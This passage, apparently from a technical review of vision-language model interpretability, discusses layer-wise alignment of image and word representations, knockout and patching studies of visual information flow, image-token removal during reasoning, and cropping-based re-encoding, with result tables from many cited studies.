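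The Mid-Layer Leap cannot explain why Wybitul and colleagues found matches with words from the same early layer. However, they subtracted an average from both the image and the word, which removes any constant offset between the modalities. An autoencoder trained on text does not correct for this offset, so its error would increase even if the image and the word shared the rest of their representation. The autoencoder study also averages over every image token, and Fan and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of these tokens in the models they studied carry nothing specific to the image.

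### Reading the picture before or after the question

The result also depends on which token position a researcher tests. A test at the last position can find a match only after attention has brought visual information there, a delay that doesn't affect tests at the image tokens. The middle-layer result of Palacios and colleagues and the early-layer results of Krojer and colleagues could therefore both be correct for the same model, since the first concerns the use of visual information and the second concerns its presence.

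When the question comes before the picture in a prompt, information from the question can reach the image tokens. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) used this order in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B pictures of coloured shapes with questions such as "What shapes are above the green square?" and trained a probe to predict from a shape's image tokens whether the question was about that shape.

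In Qwen2.5-VL, the probe performed at chance in the early layers and best in the middle to late ones. When the text before the image only described objects, the probe stayed at chance in every layer. The model therefore marked the relevant object in the image tokens themselves, after combining the image with the question.

To test whether this mark affects answers, the researchers averaged the difference between an object's vectors when it was the target and when it was not. In a picture with one green shape, adding this average difference to a blue cross's vectors could make the model count two green shapes. This worked about 60 per cent of the time for counting and almost always for yes-or-no and spatial questions. Differences computed from simple shapes also worked on photographs, and most transferred from one kind of question to another.

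In later layers, asking about an object also strengthened the representation of its colour and shape in the object's image tokens. Freezing those tokens made the model less confident in the right answer, even when the freeze began in the final layers. So image tokens can change in ways that matter even when their cosine similarity between layers is high, because adding a short vector to a long one barely changes its direction.

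### How much depends on training

Training can change the layer at which images and words meet, even if the architecture stays the same. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes models trained with an extra constraint that pushes image tokens towards the language model's existing features. From the first layer onwards, these models' image tokens were as easy to rebuild from text features as text tokens were. Without the constraint, image tokens reached that level only in the last layers of a Gemma model, and never in a LLaMA model.

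The early and late results come partly from different generations of Gemma. Gemma 2 was trained only on text and then kept frozen, while the language model in Gemma 3 was trained on images too. Wybitul and colleagues call Gemma 3 an adapter model, while *Too Late to Recall* calls it native. The change in training may well have made image and text representations match in earlier layers, but the studies used different measures, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Palacios and colleagues say they have not yet tested native models.

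The language model does not need training on images to produce the kind of early match that Krojer and colleagues measured, because it was frozen in nine of the models they studied. Even image tokens from DINOv2, which had learned without captions, were interpretable from the input onwards, and only the connector had learned to place them near suitable words. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also points to the connector as the reason features fitted to image tokens differ most from text features in the early layers.

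Calling the meeting point "layer 1" can also make it sound earlier than it is. A word arrives there straight from a lookup table, but a picture has already passed through the whole vision encoder. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, studied when encoders connect photographs of objects with pictures of their written names. They trained classifiers on one kind of picture and tested them on the other.

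In a version of CLIP with about a billion parameters, object recognition began to improve steeply at about 40 per cent of the encoder's depth, and word recognition at about 60 per cent. Classifiers began to transfer between photographs and written names only after 90 per cent. DINO and MAE, encoders of the same size trained without captions, showed almost no transfer at any depth. In a model that uses CLIP's encoder, a concept may therefore be largely formed before the language model begins.

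### Facts that a name retrieves and a picture does not

Matching images to words early would be most useful for knowledge that the language model learned from text. A model asked which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in can look up the answer from the name. If the glacier appears only in a photograph, the model has to recognise it before recalling the country. Researchers call this the two-hop problem.

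In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 models on pictures from Wikipedia, with questions about the things shown. They counted only questions where the model could name the thing in the picture, and continued until each model had answered 1,000 of these. For each adapter model, they asked the language model it was built from the same questions, with the name supplied. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures than with names.

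The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, first when they answer directly and then when they are told to reason in a few sentences.

| Model | Name, direct | Picture, direct | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
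| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

The LLaVA models lost the most, 36 to 44 per cent of their original accuracy. Some of the other differences, such as the two points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, are small enough to be chance. The comparison is also less reliable for adapter models, because training on images changed the language models inside the LLaVA systems, which may have lost some facts altogether. A test that gave the names to the tuned model would have ruled this out.

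### The layers that a late name misses

To find where recall takes place, the researchers added noise to the tokens that identify the thing and estimated which parts of the network carried the effect. With names, two places stood out in every language model: the early layers at the name, where feedforward blocks retrieve facts about it, and the middle-to-late layers at the last position. With pictures, the three LLaVA models tested used only the second place, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both.

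The team found a possible reason by training probes to identify the pictured object from the question's tokens, using 50 kinds of object. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers, by which point the early feedforward blocks had already run. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probes did well at every layer.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that image tokens already have recognisable meanings at the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B. This is partly because the probes read the question's tokens, not the image's. The Mid-Layer Leap suggests a second reason. If image tokens enter the model in a form that words reach only in the middle layers, the early feedforward blocks receive vectors they did not learn to process. The tokens would then be recognisable as a glacier without triggering the lookup that the glacier's name triggers. Nobody has yet tested this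 explanation directly.

For a causal test, the team collected 100 questions for each of the three LLaVA models. The model had answered each question wrongly from the picture, while its original language model had answered it correctly from the name. The team then copied the early feedforward outputs for the name into the model as it processed the picture. This corrected 35 per cent of the wrong answers on average, compared with 16 per cent when they copied the same outputs to random positions.

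The picture contains no tokens for the name, so the researchers had to choose where to insert the outputs. They chose the position they estimated would most favour the original language model's answer, and they reported the best range of layers. Some of the advantage over random positions may therefore come from these choices. The test shows that early-layer outputs for a name contain what many of the failed answers lack, but it does not prove that the model failed to produce those outputs because images and words meet too late in its layers.

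Back-patching, which moves late image-token vectors to earlier layers and helped in other tasks, recovered only 13 per cent. It should have done better if timing were the whole problem. However, it moved only the image-token vectors, while the probes found the pictured thing's identity at the question's tokens. Venhoff and colleagues also mention a rival explanation, proposed by Ido Cohen and others in 2024, that too few layers remain for recall once the model has processed the image. The 35 per cent recovery favours the account based on missed early layers, but both problems could occur together.

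### Writing the name down

A model that writes "Perito Moreno Glacier" before it answers names the subject of the picture in text tokens, which pass through the early layers like any other name. This should help most when the model recognizes the subject too late. Reasoning improved answers from pictures in 13 of the 14 models and usually helped more with pictures than with names. It closed the gap between pictures and names for both Pixtral models and more than half of it for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but LLaVA-1.5-7B scored a point lower with reasoning.

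The gains from reasoning cannot all come from compensating for late recognition. Gemma-3-12B had no gap to close, but reasoning still raised its accuracy by six points with pictures and only one point with names. The picture instructions also asked the model to describe the image, which may have helped in other ways.

More recent tests avoid the problem with the original comparison by giving the name to the vision-language model itself. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), the researchers keep the image and only replace a phrase such as "the building shown" with the building's name. If the model then answers correctly, they classify the fact as one it can't recall from the picture. If the answer is still wrong, they classify the fact as unknown to the model.

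*GraphSeer* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of 500 difficult questions. The model could name the pictured thing in 35 per cent of cases in one set and 47 per cent in the other. It answered 6 and 11 per cent of the questions from the photograph, and 8 and 14 per cent when the question included the name. The model did worse when it had to rely on the photograph, but most of its failures remained once it had the name, so having images and words meet at an earlier layer could not have prevented them.

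*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) identifies recognition as the main bottleneck for models that reason before they answer. General descriptions of the image helped these models only slightly, while a clue to the identity of the thing pictured helped substantially. Writing lets a model use its early layers a second time, but only if it can correctly name what is in the picture.

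## Do later layers still need the image?

Once a model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", it may need little more from the photograph. When a model answers in one word, it has no earlier output to draw on, so its late layers must get the visual information either from the image tokens or from question tokens that picked it up in earlier layers. Two knockout studies of LLaVA models reached opposite conclusions about which of these happens.

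### Two knockout studies that disagree

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, put 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" to LLaVA-1.5. They started its reply with "It is a", so the next word had to name the object. Replacing the object's image tokens and their immediate neighbours with an average token made 87 per cent of the correct answers wrong, while replacing 40 random tokens changed none. They then left the tokens intact but stopped the last position from attending to them. Blocking attention in layers 1 to 10 had no effect. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82 per cent of its original level, and blocking it in all layers reduced it to 67 per cent. They concluded that the last position gets information about the object directly from the image tokens, mainly in the middle to late layers.

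However, 67 per cent is a lot to keep if this is the only route, so the information must also have reached the answer another way. Neo and colleagues did not test whether it went through the question's tokens.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did test this. They used six types of question about photographs from a collection called GQA, with about 900 questions of each type, and report mainly on the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured

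change = 100 · (p₂ − p₁) / p₁

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the model's answer before and after blocking. A fall from 0.8 to 0.32 is a change of −60 per cent.

Stopping the question's tokens from reading the image lowered the probability by about 60 per cent on average in the first few layers, and by about 21 per cent around layer 10 for four of the six types. The first drop came mostly from losing access to parts of the image outside the relevant objects, and the second mostly from losing access to the objects themselves. In the middle layers, stopping the last position from reading the question lowered the probability by up to about 30 per cent. Stopping the last position from reading the image had almost no effect, though there was a slight one on questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" Zhang and colleagues concluded that visual information goes from the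 image to the question and from there to the answer.

Differences in set-up could explain part of the disagreement. In three of the six GQA types, the question includes two possible answers, such as "wood or metal", while Neo and colleagues offered no options. Also, when nine of the 40 layers are blocked, the last position can still attend to the image in the other 31, so the test can miss a direct pathway that works at several depths.

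The large early drop may have another cause. In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) stopped the text from attending to the image in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and accuracy on GQA fell from 61.95 to 57.41 per cent. When they instead moved all of that attention onto a single, randomly chosen image token, accuracy was 61.98 per cent. One random token is unlikely to contain the information needed to answer the questions, so blocking attention apparently lowered accuracy by disrupting the attention weights, which in the first layer have to fall on some image token, rather than by withholding visual information.

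### Which tokens the answer follows

Salazar and colleagues addressed the dispute with patching rather than by removing a connection. They gave the model two contradictory pictures, one in the image tokens and one in the text tokens, and checked which one its answer matched.

They first paired pictures that require different answers to the same question. In simple drawings of coloured shapes, they changed only the shape or its position. For natural scenes, they mirrored the image, which swaps left and right, or used a photograph of a different object. They kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both pictures. While the model processed the first picture, they replaced the vectors of all text tokens at every layer with those from its run on the second.

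The tests covered three tasks. Recognition asks what an object is, relations asks where one object is relative to another, and localisation asks where an object is in the picture. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, in per cent:

| Task | Pictures | Answer follows the image tokens | Answer follows the text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 100 | 0 |
| Recognition | Natural scenes | 96.7 | 3.3 |
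| Relations | Drawings | 2.0 | 98.0 |
| Relations | Natural scenes | 8.6 | 91.4 |
| Localisation | Drawings | 100 | 0 |
| Localisation | Natural scenes | 10.1 | 89.9 |

To find out when the information moves, the team patched one layer at a time and computed the restoration score, which runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect). For relations, patching the image tokens had an effect in the early layers, patching the text tokens in the middle layers, and patching the last position in the final layers. Once the information had moved into the text tokens, changing the image tokens no longer affected the answer. For recognition, patching the image tokens had an effect throughout the network, and patching the text tokens had none at any layer.

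Whether late layers need the image tokens depends on the question the model is asked. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the image tokens mainly supply properties such as an object's identity, and that the model compares and combines these properties in the text tokens. They classify a question like "What is left of the circle?" as recognition, because the answer is an object or a property, not a direction. This distinction could explain why Cui and colleagues found that the last position reads image tokens directly, while Kang and colleagues, who asked about directions, found locations attached to the words for objects.

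Localisation is harder to explain because the question was the same for drawings and natural scenes. The drawings contained a single shape, but in a crowded photograph the model may have to find the right object before it can determine its position. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this extra step involves the text tokens.

The wording of the prompt also matters if it changes the task. When the researchers added a list of permitted answers, text patching in several layers began to substantially affect recognition. Accuracy barely changed, so a difference in difficulty does not explain the shift. Paraphrasing the question without adding options did not change the pathway.

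A likely reason is that the model can add visual information to the words in the options. At the word "square" in a list, for example, it can record whether the picture contains a square. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong et al., 2026) found something similar in videos. The models had to choose between two Italian descriptions of a scene that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. Visual information entered mainly at the words of the two descriptions, and nouns played an important part.

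The larger Qwen3-VL models showed the same pattern, although for relations in drawings the text share was 79.5 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model and 100 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model. Unlike these models, LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text tokens for localisation even in drawings. The result for recognition in photographs is based on only 61 pairs.

Patching also has a weakness, because it makes the image and text tokens contradict each other, which no ordinary input does. Even if the model's output follows the image tokens in that case, the text tokens could still contribute when the two agree.

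### What a blocked model falls back on

The text tokens contain more information than the model normally uses. Salazar and colleagues showed this with their noise test, in which only the text-token vectors come from a run with the real picture. Qwen3-VL-4B still recognised every shape in the drawings and 81.9 per cent of the objects in photographs (91.7 per cent with a black image instead of noise). In natural scenes, it answered 94.9 per cent of the relation questions and 95.8 per cent of the localisation questions correctly. These percentages cover only questions the model had answered correctly with the picture.

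For localisation in drawings, the same test gave a restoration score of only 0.08 but an accuracy of 100 per cent. The model's top answer was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, which left almost no probability for the four permitted directions, but it still ranked the right one highest among those four. A researcher who saw only the restoration score would have concluded that the text tokens did not contain the position.

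The team also ran knockouts on the same model, blocking each connection at every layer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Pictures | Last position cannot read image | Text cannot read image | Last position cannot read text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition | Natural scenes | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations | Drawings | 0 | −10.5 | 0 |
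| Relations | Natural scenes | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation | Drawings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Localisation | Natural scenes | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Patching, which shows which connection the model's answer follows when both are open, had shown that recognition normally depends on the direct pathway. That pathway appears to do nothing in the first column alone because a knockout shows what a model can do without a connection. When the researchers closed the pathway, the model used the information in the text tokens instead. This also explains how Neo and colleagues could find a direct pathway even though removing it left most answers intact.

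The text tokens can replace the direct pathway almost completely, but blocking the text from the image lowered scores on relations by up to 34.9 points, a loss the direct pathway could not fully make up for.

The last column is puzzling because performance on relations should drop when the last position cannot read the text. Salazar and colleagues did not block the special tokens that mark the structure of the conversation, so these may have passed the information on. The model may also have switched to the direct pathway, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

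LLaVA-1.5-7B is a more serious exception. When an attention knockout stopped its text tokens from reading the image, shape recognition fell from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as with no image. Yet patching had shown broadly the same pathways as in Qwen3-VL. Either LLaVA has no working fallback when text tokens can't read the image, or the knockout disrupted its attention weights, as Fan and colleagues found in the same model's first layers.

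### Removing the image during a long answer

Tests with one-word answers don't show whether a model goes back to the image while it works through a problem. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested this by removing all image tokens from eight models in two ways. In the first, they let the model generate a set number of tokens with the image available, then deleted the image tokens' stored keys and values at every layer. In the second, they kept the image tokens out of the last few layers for the whole answer.

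The table shows the percentage accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which has 36 layers. WeMath contains math problems with diagrams, and LogicVista contains visual logic puzzles.

| Image tokens removed | WeMath | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.3 | 50.9 |
| After 50 generated tokens | 64.6 | 34.4 |
| After 100 | 69.9 | 42.9 |
| After 200 | 71.7 | 49.1 |
| After 300 | 72.0 | 50.7 |
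| From the last 5 layers | 73.1 | 47.5 |
| From the last 10 layers | 70.5 | 40.0 |
| From the last 15 layers | 52.1 | 26.1 |

On WeMath, the model's accuracy fell by less than a point when the image was removed after 200 tokens, but by almost eight points when it was removed after 50. The drop was larger on LogicVista, where removing the image after 50 tokens lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, about a third of the total, and removing it after 100 lowered it by eight. The 32-billion-parameter model depended on the image for longer. Its accuracy fell from 51.6 per cent to 27.9 when the image was removed after 50 tokens and to 46.0 when it was removed after 200, so a stronger model may not depend on the image any less.

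In all the models, attention to the image similarly peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the text the model had already written increased. Attention weights alone are weak evidence of what a model uses, so Sammani and Deligiannis added the removals.

The results for late removal understate how much the model needs the image, because removal cannot affect answers that have already ended. Suppose that 70 per cent of answers end within 200 tokens, and that removing the image at that point lowers accuracy on the rest by ten percentage points. Overall accuracy then falls by only three points. On HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions designed to mislead, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 109 tokens, so removing the image after 200 tested little. Accuracy on only the answers still in progress at removal would be more informative.

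The video tokens were removed earlier, which makes the video result stronger in one respect. On MMVU, a set of expert-level questions about videos, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.6 per cent with the video tokens and 56.0 per cent when they were removed after 50 generated tokens.

### Removing the image from the upper layers

Removing the image tokens from only the later layers tests more directly what those layers need. Each new token still passes through lower layers that can read the image, but the upper layers can use only what those layers pass on. On WeMath, removing the image tokens from the last five layers did not reduce accuracy. On LogicVista, it lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and removing them from the last 15 layers roughly halved accuracy, so the middle layers evidently still read the image.

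Losing the image tokens can also change how a model answers. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost them in its last 15 layers, its average answer on HallusionBench grew from 109 to 268 tokens and its score fell from 74.6 to 68.0. Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that the model was compensating with extra reasoning and invented detail.

Fan and colleagues found a similar boundary in the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its accuracy on GQA fell from 61.95 to 59.13 per cent when they discarded the image tokens from layer 20 onwards, but only to 61.91 per cent when they discarded them from layer 26. When they skipped the image tokens only at layer 20, accuracy was 61.66 per cent. Access to the image at layer 20 was therefore not essential, but some later layers still used the image.

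In the middle layers, a few image tokens were enough to preserve most of the accuracy. Fan and colleagues kept only the tokens whose removal noticeably changed what the last position received from attention. On average, about ten of 576 remained, and accuracy on GQA fell by 0.7 points. The full pruning method, which also limits attention to the image in the early layers and drops it in the late ones, caused a larger fall in the newer InternVL2.5-8B, from 63.6 to 58.8 per cent.

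*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked every later token, not just the last one, from reading an object's image tokens. This kept the model from switching between the direct and text-mediated pathways, as it could in the comparisons above. In LLaVA models, blocking hurt performance badly in the early to middle layers but very little in the later ones. The availability of a second pathway therefore does not fully explain why the later layers can do without the object's tokens.

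*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that removing image tokens in early layers affects longer text more than short answers, because the model uses the image again for each new token it generates. The longer text came close to the intact model's output only when the image tokens remained until the later layers.

Fan and colleagues found the same contrast when they deleted the image's stored keys and values after the model had processed the prompt. Accuracy on GQA, where answers are a word or a short phrase, fell from 62.0 to 61.7 per cent. The score on MM-Vet, which requires longer answers, fell from 31.2 to 26.1. The model had already worked out the first word of its answer before the deletion, and on GQA that word is often the whole answer. When they deleted only the entries in layers 26 to 32, the MM-Vet score was 31.1, so the last layers hardly used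 the image even in longer answers.

### An attempt to measure the handover

These interventions show whether an answer survives, but not how much information each group of tokens contains. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure this with partial information decomposition. At each layer, they averaged the image-token vectors into one vector V and the question-token vectors into another, L. They then split what the two together reveal about the correct answer Y into four parts:

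I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

R is redundant information, which either vector provides alone. U_V is information available only from the image vector, and U_L is information available only from the question vector. S is synergy, the information that requires both vectors. For example, if the picture shows whether a door is wood or metal and the question's tokens have already absorbed this, the door's material counts towards R while it can still be read from the image vector, and towards U_L once it can't.

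In LLaVA-1.5-7B, U_V was highest in the first two layers and then declined, while U_L rose steeply from about layer 19. At the last layer, averaged over six types of GQA question, U_L made up about 82 per cent of the total and U_V about 6 per cent. The results for LLaVA-1.6-7B were almost the same. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into the language representation instead of keeping the two side by side.

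That conclusion fits the patching results for relations, but the label "language-unique" is easy to misread because it describes where information is at a given layer, not where it came from. Even if an answer depends entirely on the picture, all of that information counts as language-unique when only the question's tokens still contain it.

There are also reasons to doubt the numbers. An object may occupy only a few of the hundreds of image tokens, so averaging them all can hide detail that the last position would read directly. The estimates also seem far too large. One of the six types consists of yes-or-no questions, whose answers contain at most one bit, but the four parts for this type add up to 13.6 bits. Wu and colleagues reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions, treat them as normally distributed, and present the result as a stable stand-in for the true decomposition. Synergy is below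 2 per cent in the abstract, but nearly 6 per cent when calculated from the averages in the paper's table.

In their causal test on LLaVA-1.6-7B, Wu and colleagues blocked the question's tokens from reading the image at every layer. U_L rose by 9.5 per cent for questions about an object's location, when it should have fallen. They call this compensation, but the question's tokens should have had almost no visual information to compensate with. It seems more likely that part of U_L measures something other than visual evidence that has moved into the text.

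### Internal code or written notes?

When a model still answers correctly after its image tokens are removed 200 tokens into its response, there are two possible explanations. The vectors at the question and answer positions may contain the information it needs in an internal code. Or the model may have written "the triangle has sides of 3 and 4 cm" around its 30th token and later read this back, which would work even if it had no code common to images and text. Removing the image tokens leaves both the vectors and the words in place, so the experiments of Sammani and Deligiannis cannot distinguish between these explanations.

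This objection applies less to the noise test. Qwen3-VL-4B had no notes when it answered from the question's tokens, so the vectors for those tokens must have contained the visual information. However, the test covered only short answers about objects and positions.

For longer answers, *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) provides direct evidence that the words a model writes matter. It studied questions about words in images. When the researchers shortened the models' written reasoning but left the answer in it, the models kept 58 to 97 per cent of the benefit of reasoning. When they removed the answer, no significant benefit remained. A transcript of the words in the image, which the model had written without seeing the question, provided 65 to 71 per cent of the benefit.

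When the researchers supplied the correct answer as if it were the model's own reasoning, the models adopted it at least 90 per cent of the time, but they adopted a wrong name from the same image only 23 to 37 per cent of the time. A model using only its own text could not show this difference, so the image was evidently still affecting the answer after the supplied reasoning was in place.

A way to separate the two explanations is to make the model reread its own words without the image. The researcher lets it reason for 200 tokens, removes the picture and computes every remaining vector again from the text alone. The words are then identical, but nothing in the vectors can come from the image. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler version of this check, in which a model has to answer from a written description without access to the picture.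 The accuracies in this example are invented:

| What the model has | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image tokens, original vectors and written reasoning | 72 |
| Original vectors and written reasoning | 71 |
| Written reasoning only, with vectors computed again | 60 |
| Question only | 35 |

Here the notes add 25 points and the vectors add another 11. The subtraction attributes any fact that is in both to the notes, so the researcher also needs to test the vectors without the notes. The model would first copy 200 tokens of neutral text, such as a list of numbers, and the researcher would then remove the image. If the model still answers correctly, the vectors alone were sufficient.

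The later question also matters, because a model tends to write down what it needs for the first one. In *Keep the Reasoning, Read the Image* (2026), the model first answers a reasoning question about a chart, then describes something in the same chart. By then, it may have discarded parts of the image from its limited memory to keep the reasoning text. Any detail missing from that text can come only from the remaining image tokens or from the vectors.

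Even a clear result for the vectors would not show that images and text share a code. To test that, the researcher would run the model with the picture replaced by a sentence that states the same kind of facts, such as "a blue circle is left of the square", then patch the question-token vectors from this run into the run with a picture. If the answer follows the sentence as readily as it follows vectors from a second picture, the later layers can use the same code from either source. If it follows only vectors that came from pictures, the text tokens contain visual information in a different format from the one used for facts stated in text.

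*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) offers a way to rule out notes from the start. It adds extra tokens that do not stand for any word. In the first stage of training, the question and answer can get visual information only from these tokens. In the second stage, the answer can read the image again, so a test of sufficiency would have to keep the first stage's restriction. Such a model could answer only from an internal code. But because training forced it to learn that code, its success would show what a network can learn to do, not what Qwen3-VL or LLaVA already does.

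## Does looking again, or imagining, improve reasoning?

In many tests, a second look at an image improves a model's answers. The first encoding may have been insufficient because it lost a detail, such as the number on a distant bus, that only new pixels can supply. Another possibility is that the image tokens still contain the number but the model has stopped using them, which would mean only that the model made poor use of the encoding.

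### Cropping the image and encoding it again

A model that can crop images writes some reasoning and then the coordinates of a region. A program crops that region from the original image, enlarges it, encodes it again, and adds the new image tokens to the end of the sequence. The model then continues writing until it answers or requests another crop.

A crop can add detail because models often limit the number of tokens per image. Suppose a photograph of 4,096 × 4,096 pixels gets 1,024 tokens, in a 32 × 32 grid. Each token then covers 128 × 128 pixels, and a sign of 64 × 64 pixels takes up a quarter of one token. If the program crops the 512 × 512 pixels around the sign and the crop also gets 1,024 tokens, each token covers 16 × 16 pixels, and the sign takes up 16 tokens.

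Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ReMAP*, measured how such a limit affects accuracy. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with images at full resolution and with at most 1,024 tokens per image. The limit lowered accuracy from 76.4 to 67.5 per cent on V-Star, a set of questions about small details in large photographs, and from 67.8 to 54.6 per cent on the 8K version of HR-Bench, which uses even larger images. It raised accuracy by about a percentage point or less on two sets that test reasoning across several images. Encoding can therefore lose details needed to answer a question, but mainly when the question is about something small.

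The next table shows accuracy on four sets of fine-detail questions, as reported in *Thinking Without Images* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Pixel-Reasoner and DeepEyes are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that learned to crop images. The Imagine-OPD models, which Cai and colleagues trained, describe in words what a closer look would show.

| Model | Method | V-Star | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
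|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | One pass | 74.3 | 68.0 | 63.8 | 42.3 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Crops | 80.6 | 72.9 | 66.9 | 50.1 |
| DeepEyes | Crops | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | One pass | 80.1 | 78.3 | 72.9 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | One pass | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 50.3 |
| Imagine-OPD-4B | Description in words | 88.0 | 83.3 | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| Imagine-OPD-8B | Description in words | 87.4 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 58.1 |
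| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One pass | 79.1 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 58.3 |

DeepEyes beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, by almost 16 points on V-Star and by 7 to 11 points on the other sets. But the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, without using any crops, does better than DeepEyes on both versions of HR-Bench. Learning to crop can also lower scores on other tasks. When Jiang and colleagues tested DeepEyes on MuirBench, which requires comparisons between images, it scored 48.5 per cent, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.9.

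### How much of the gain comes from the crops

DeepEyes differs from its starting model in its training as well as in its ability to crop. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the two effects. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to crop by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and saved copies of each model along the way. They then tested every copy with and without the cropping tool on six sets of questions. The difference that the tool makes is

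G = (recovered after a crop + recovered without one) − (lost after a crop + lost without one)

where "recovered" answers are wrong when the tool is absent and right when it is available, and "lost" answers are the reverse. An answer can change even if the model makes no crop, because the instructions for the tool are part of its prompt.

In an example with invented numbers, a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. Using the tool corrects 8 wrong answers but spoils 6 right ones, for a total of 72. After training, the model answers 80 correctly without the tool, and using it corrects 6 and spoils 2, for a total of 84. Training therefore raises the score with the tool by 12, but the score without it also rises by 10. The tool's net benefit grows from two answers to four only because using it spoils fewer right answers.

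In both models, Ma and colleagues found that most of the improvement was also present without crops, and that training mainly reduced the errors that the tool caused. Training did little to help the models use crops to correct answers they got wrong without them. The results cover only cropping and two fairly small models, but they mean that the gap between DeepEyes and Qwen2.5-VL-7B does not measure what new pixels contribute.

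The ReMAP system of Jiang and colleagues gives a similar result. It starts from an image with at most 1,024 tokens and can request more visual information while it reasons. For a close-up, it encodes the chosen region again and compresses the result into 32 vectors. ReMAP scored 82.2 per cent on V-Star, more than the original model at full resolution. A version without these requests still scored 79.1 per cent, compared with 67.5 per cent for the untrained model with the same token limit, so most of the improvement came from training.

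The timing of a second look also matters. When the requests followed a fixed schedule, accuracy on V-Star was 77.0 per cent, lower than with no requests.

### Describing a closer look without taking one

If training can improve answers about small details without new pixels, the original image tokens must contain more information than models normally use. Cai and colleagues tried to use that information directly. Their model receives only the original image and writes where it would look and what it would see there, such as a person by the railing holding a suitcase.

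During training, a student model writes such a description. A teacher, which is a frozen copy of the same starting model, also receives enlarged crops of the relevant regions and the correct answer. At each word of the student's text, the training compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the next word:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(w) · log [q(w) / p(w)]

where q(w) is the student's probability for word w and p(w) is the teacher's. If the student gives "red" and "blue" 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. Training lowers it by moving the student towards "red", the word that the crop supports.

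The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 80.1 to 88.0 per cent on V-Star and by 5 to 7 points on the other three sets. Both the crops and the answer contributed. A teacher given only the answer raised the V-Star score to 82.2 per cent, and one given only the crops raised it to 87.4 per cent. On HR-Bench 4K, each alone added at most 1.5 points, but together they added 5. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers reached 83.8 per cent on V-Star.

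The trained model answers questions without crops, so any detail it reads correctly must have survived the first encoding. This is the best evidence that models keep visual detail they do not use. However, Cai and colleagues trained only on questions that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had already answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. The model could therefore often read the relevant detail before training, and training may mostly have made it more reliable. It would still be unable to read a number too small for the encoder to register. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports a related failure, in which a model misread an image, generated extra visual tokens to examine it again and did not correct the mistake.

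### Losing touch with the image during long reasoning

A model can also use a detail early and neglect it later. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and made them answer immediately. Accuracy first rose as the models reasoned longer, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on the image, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak.

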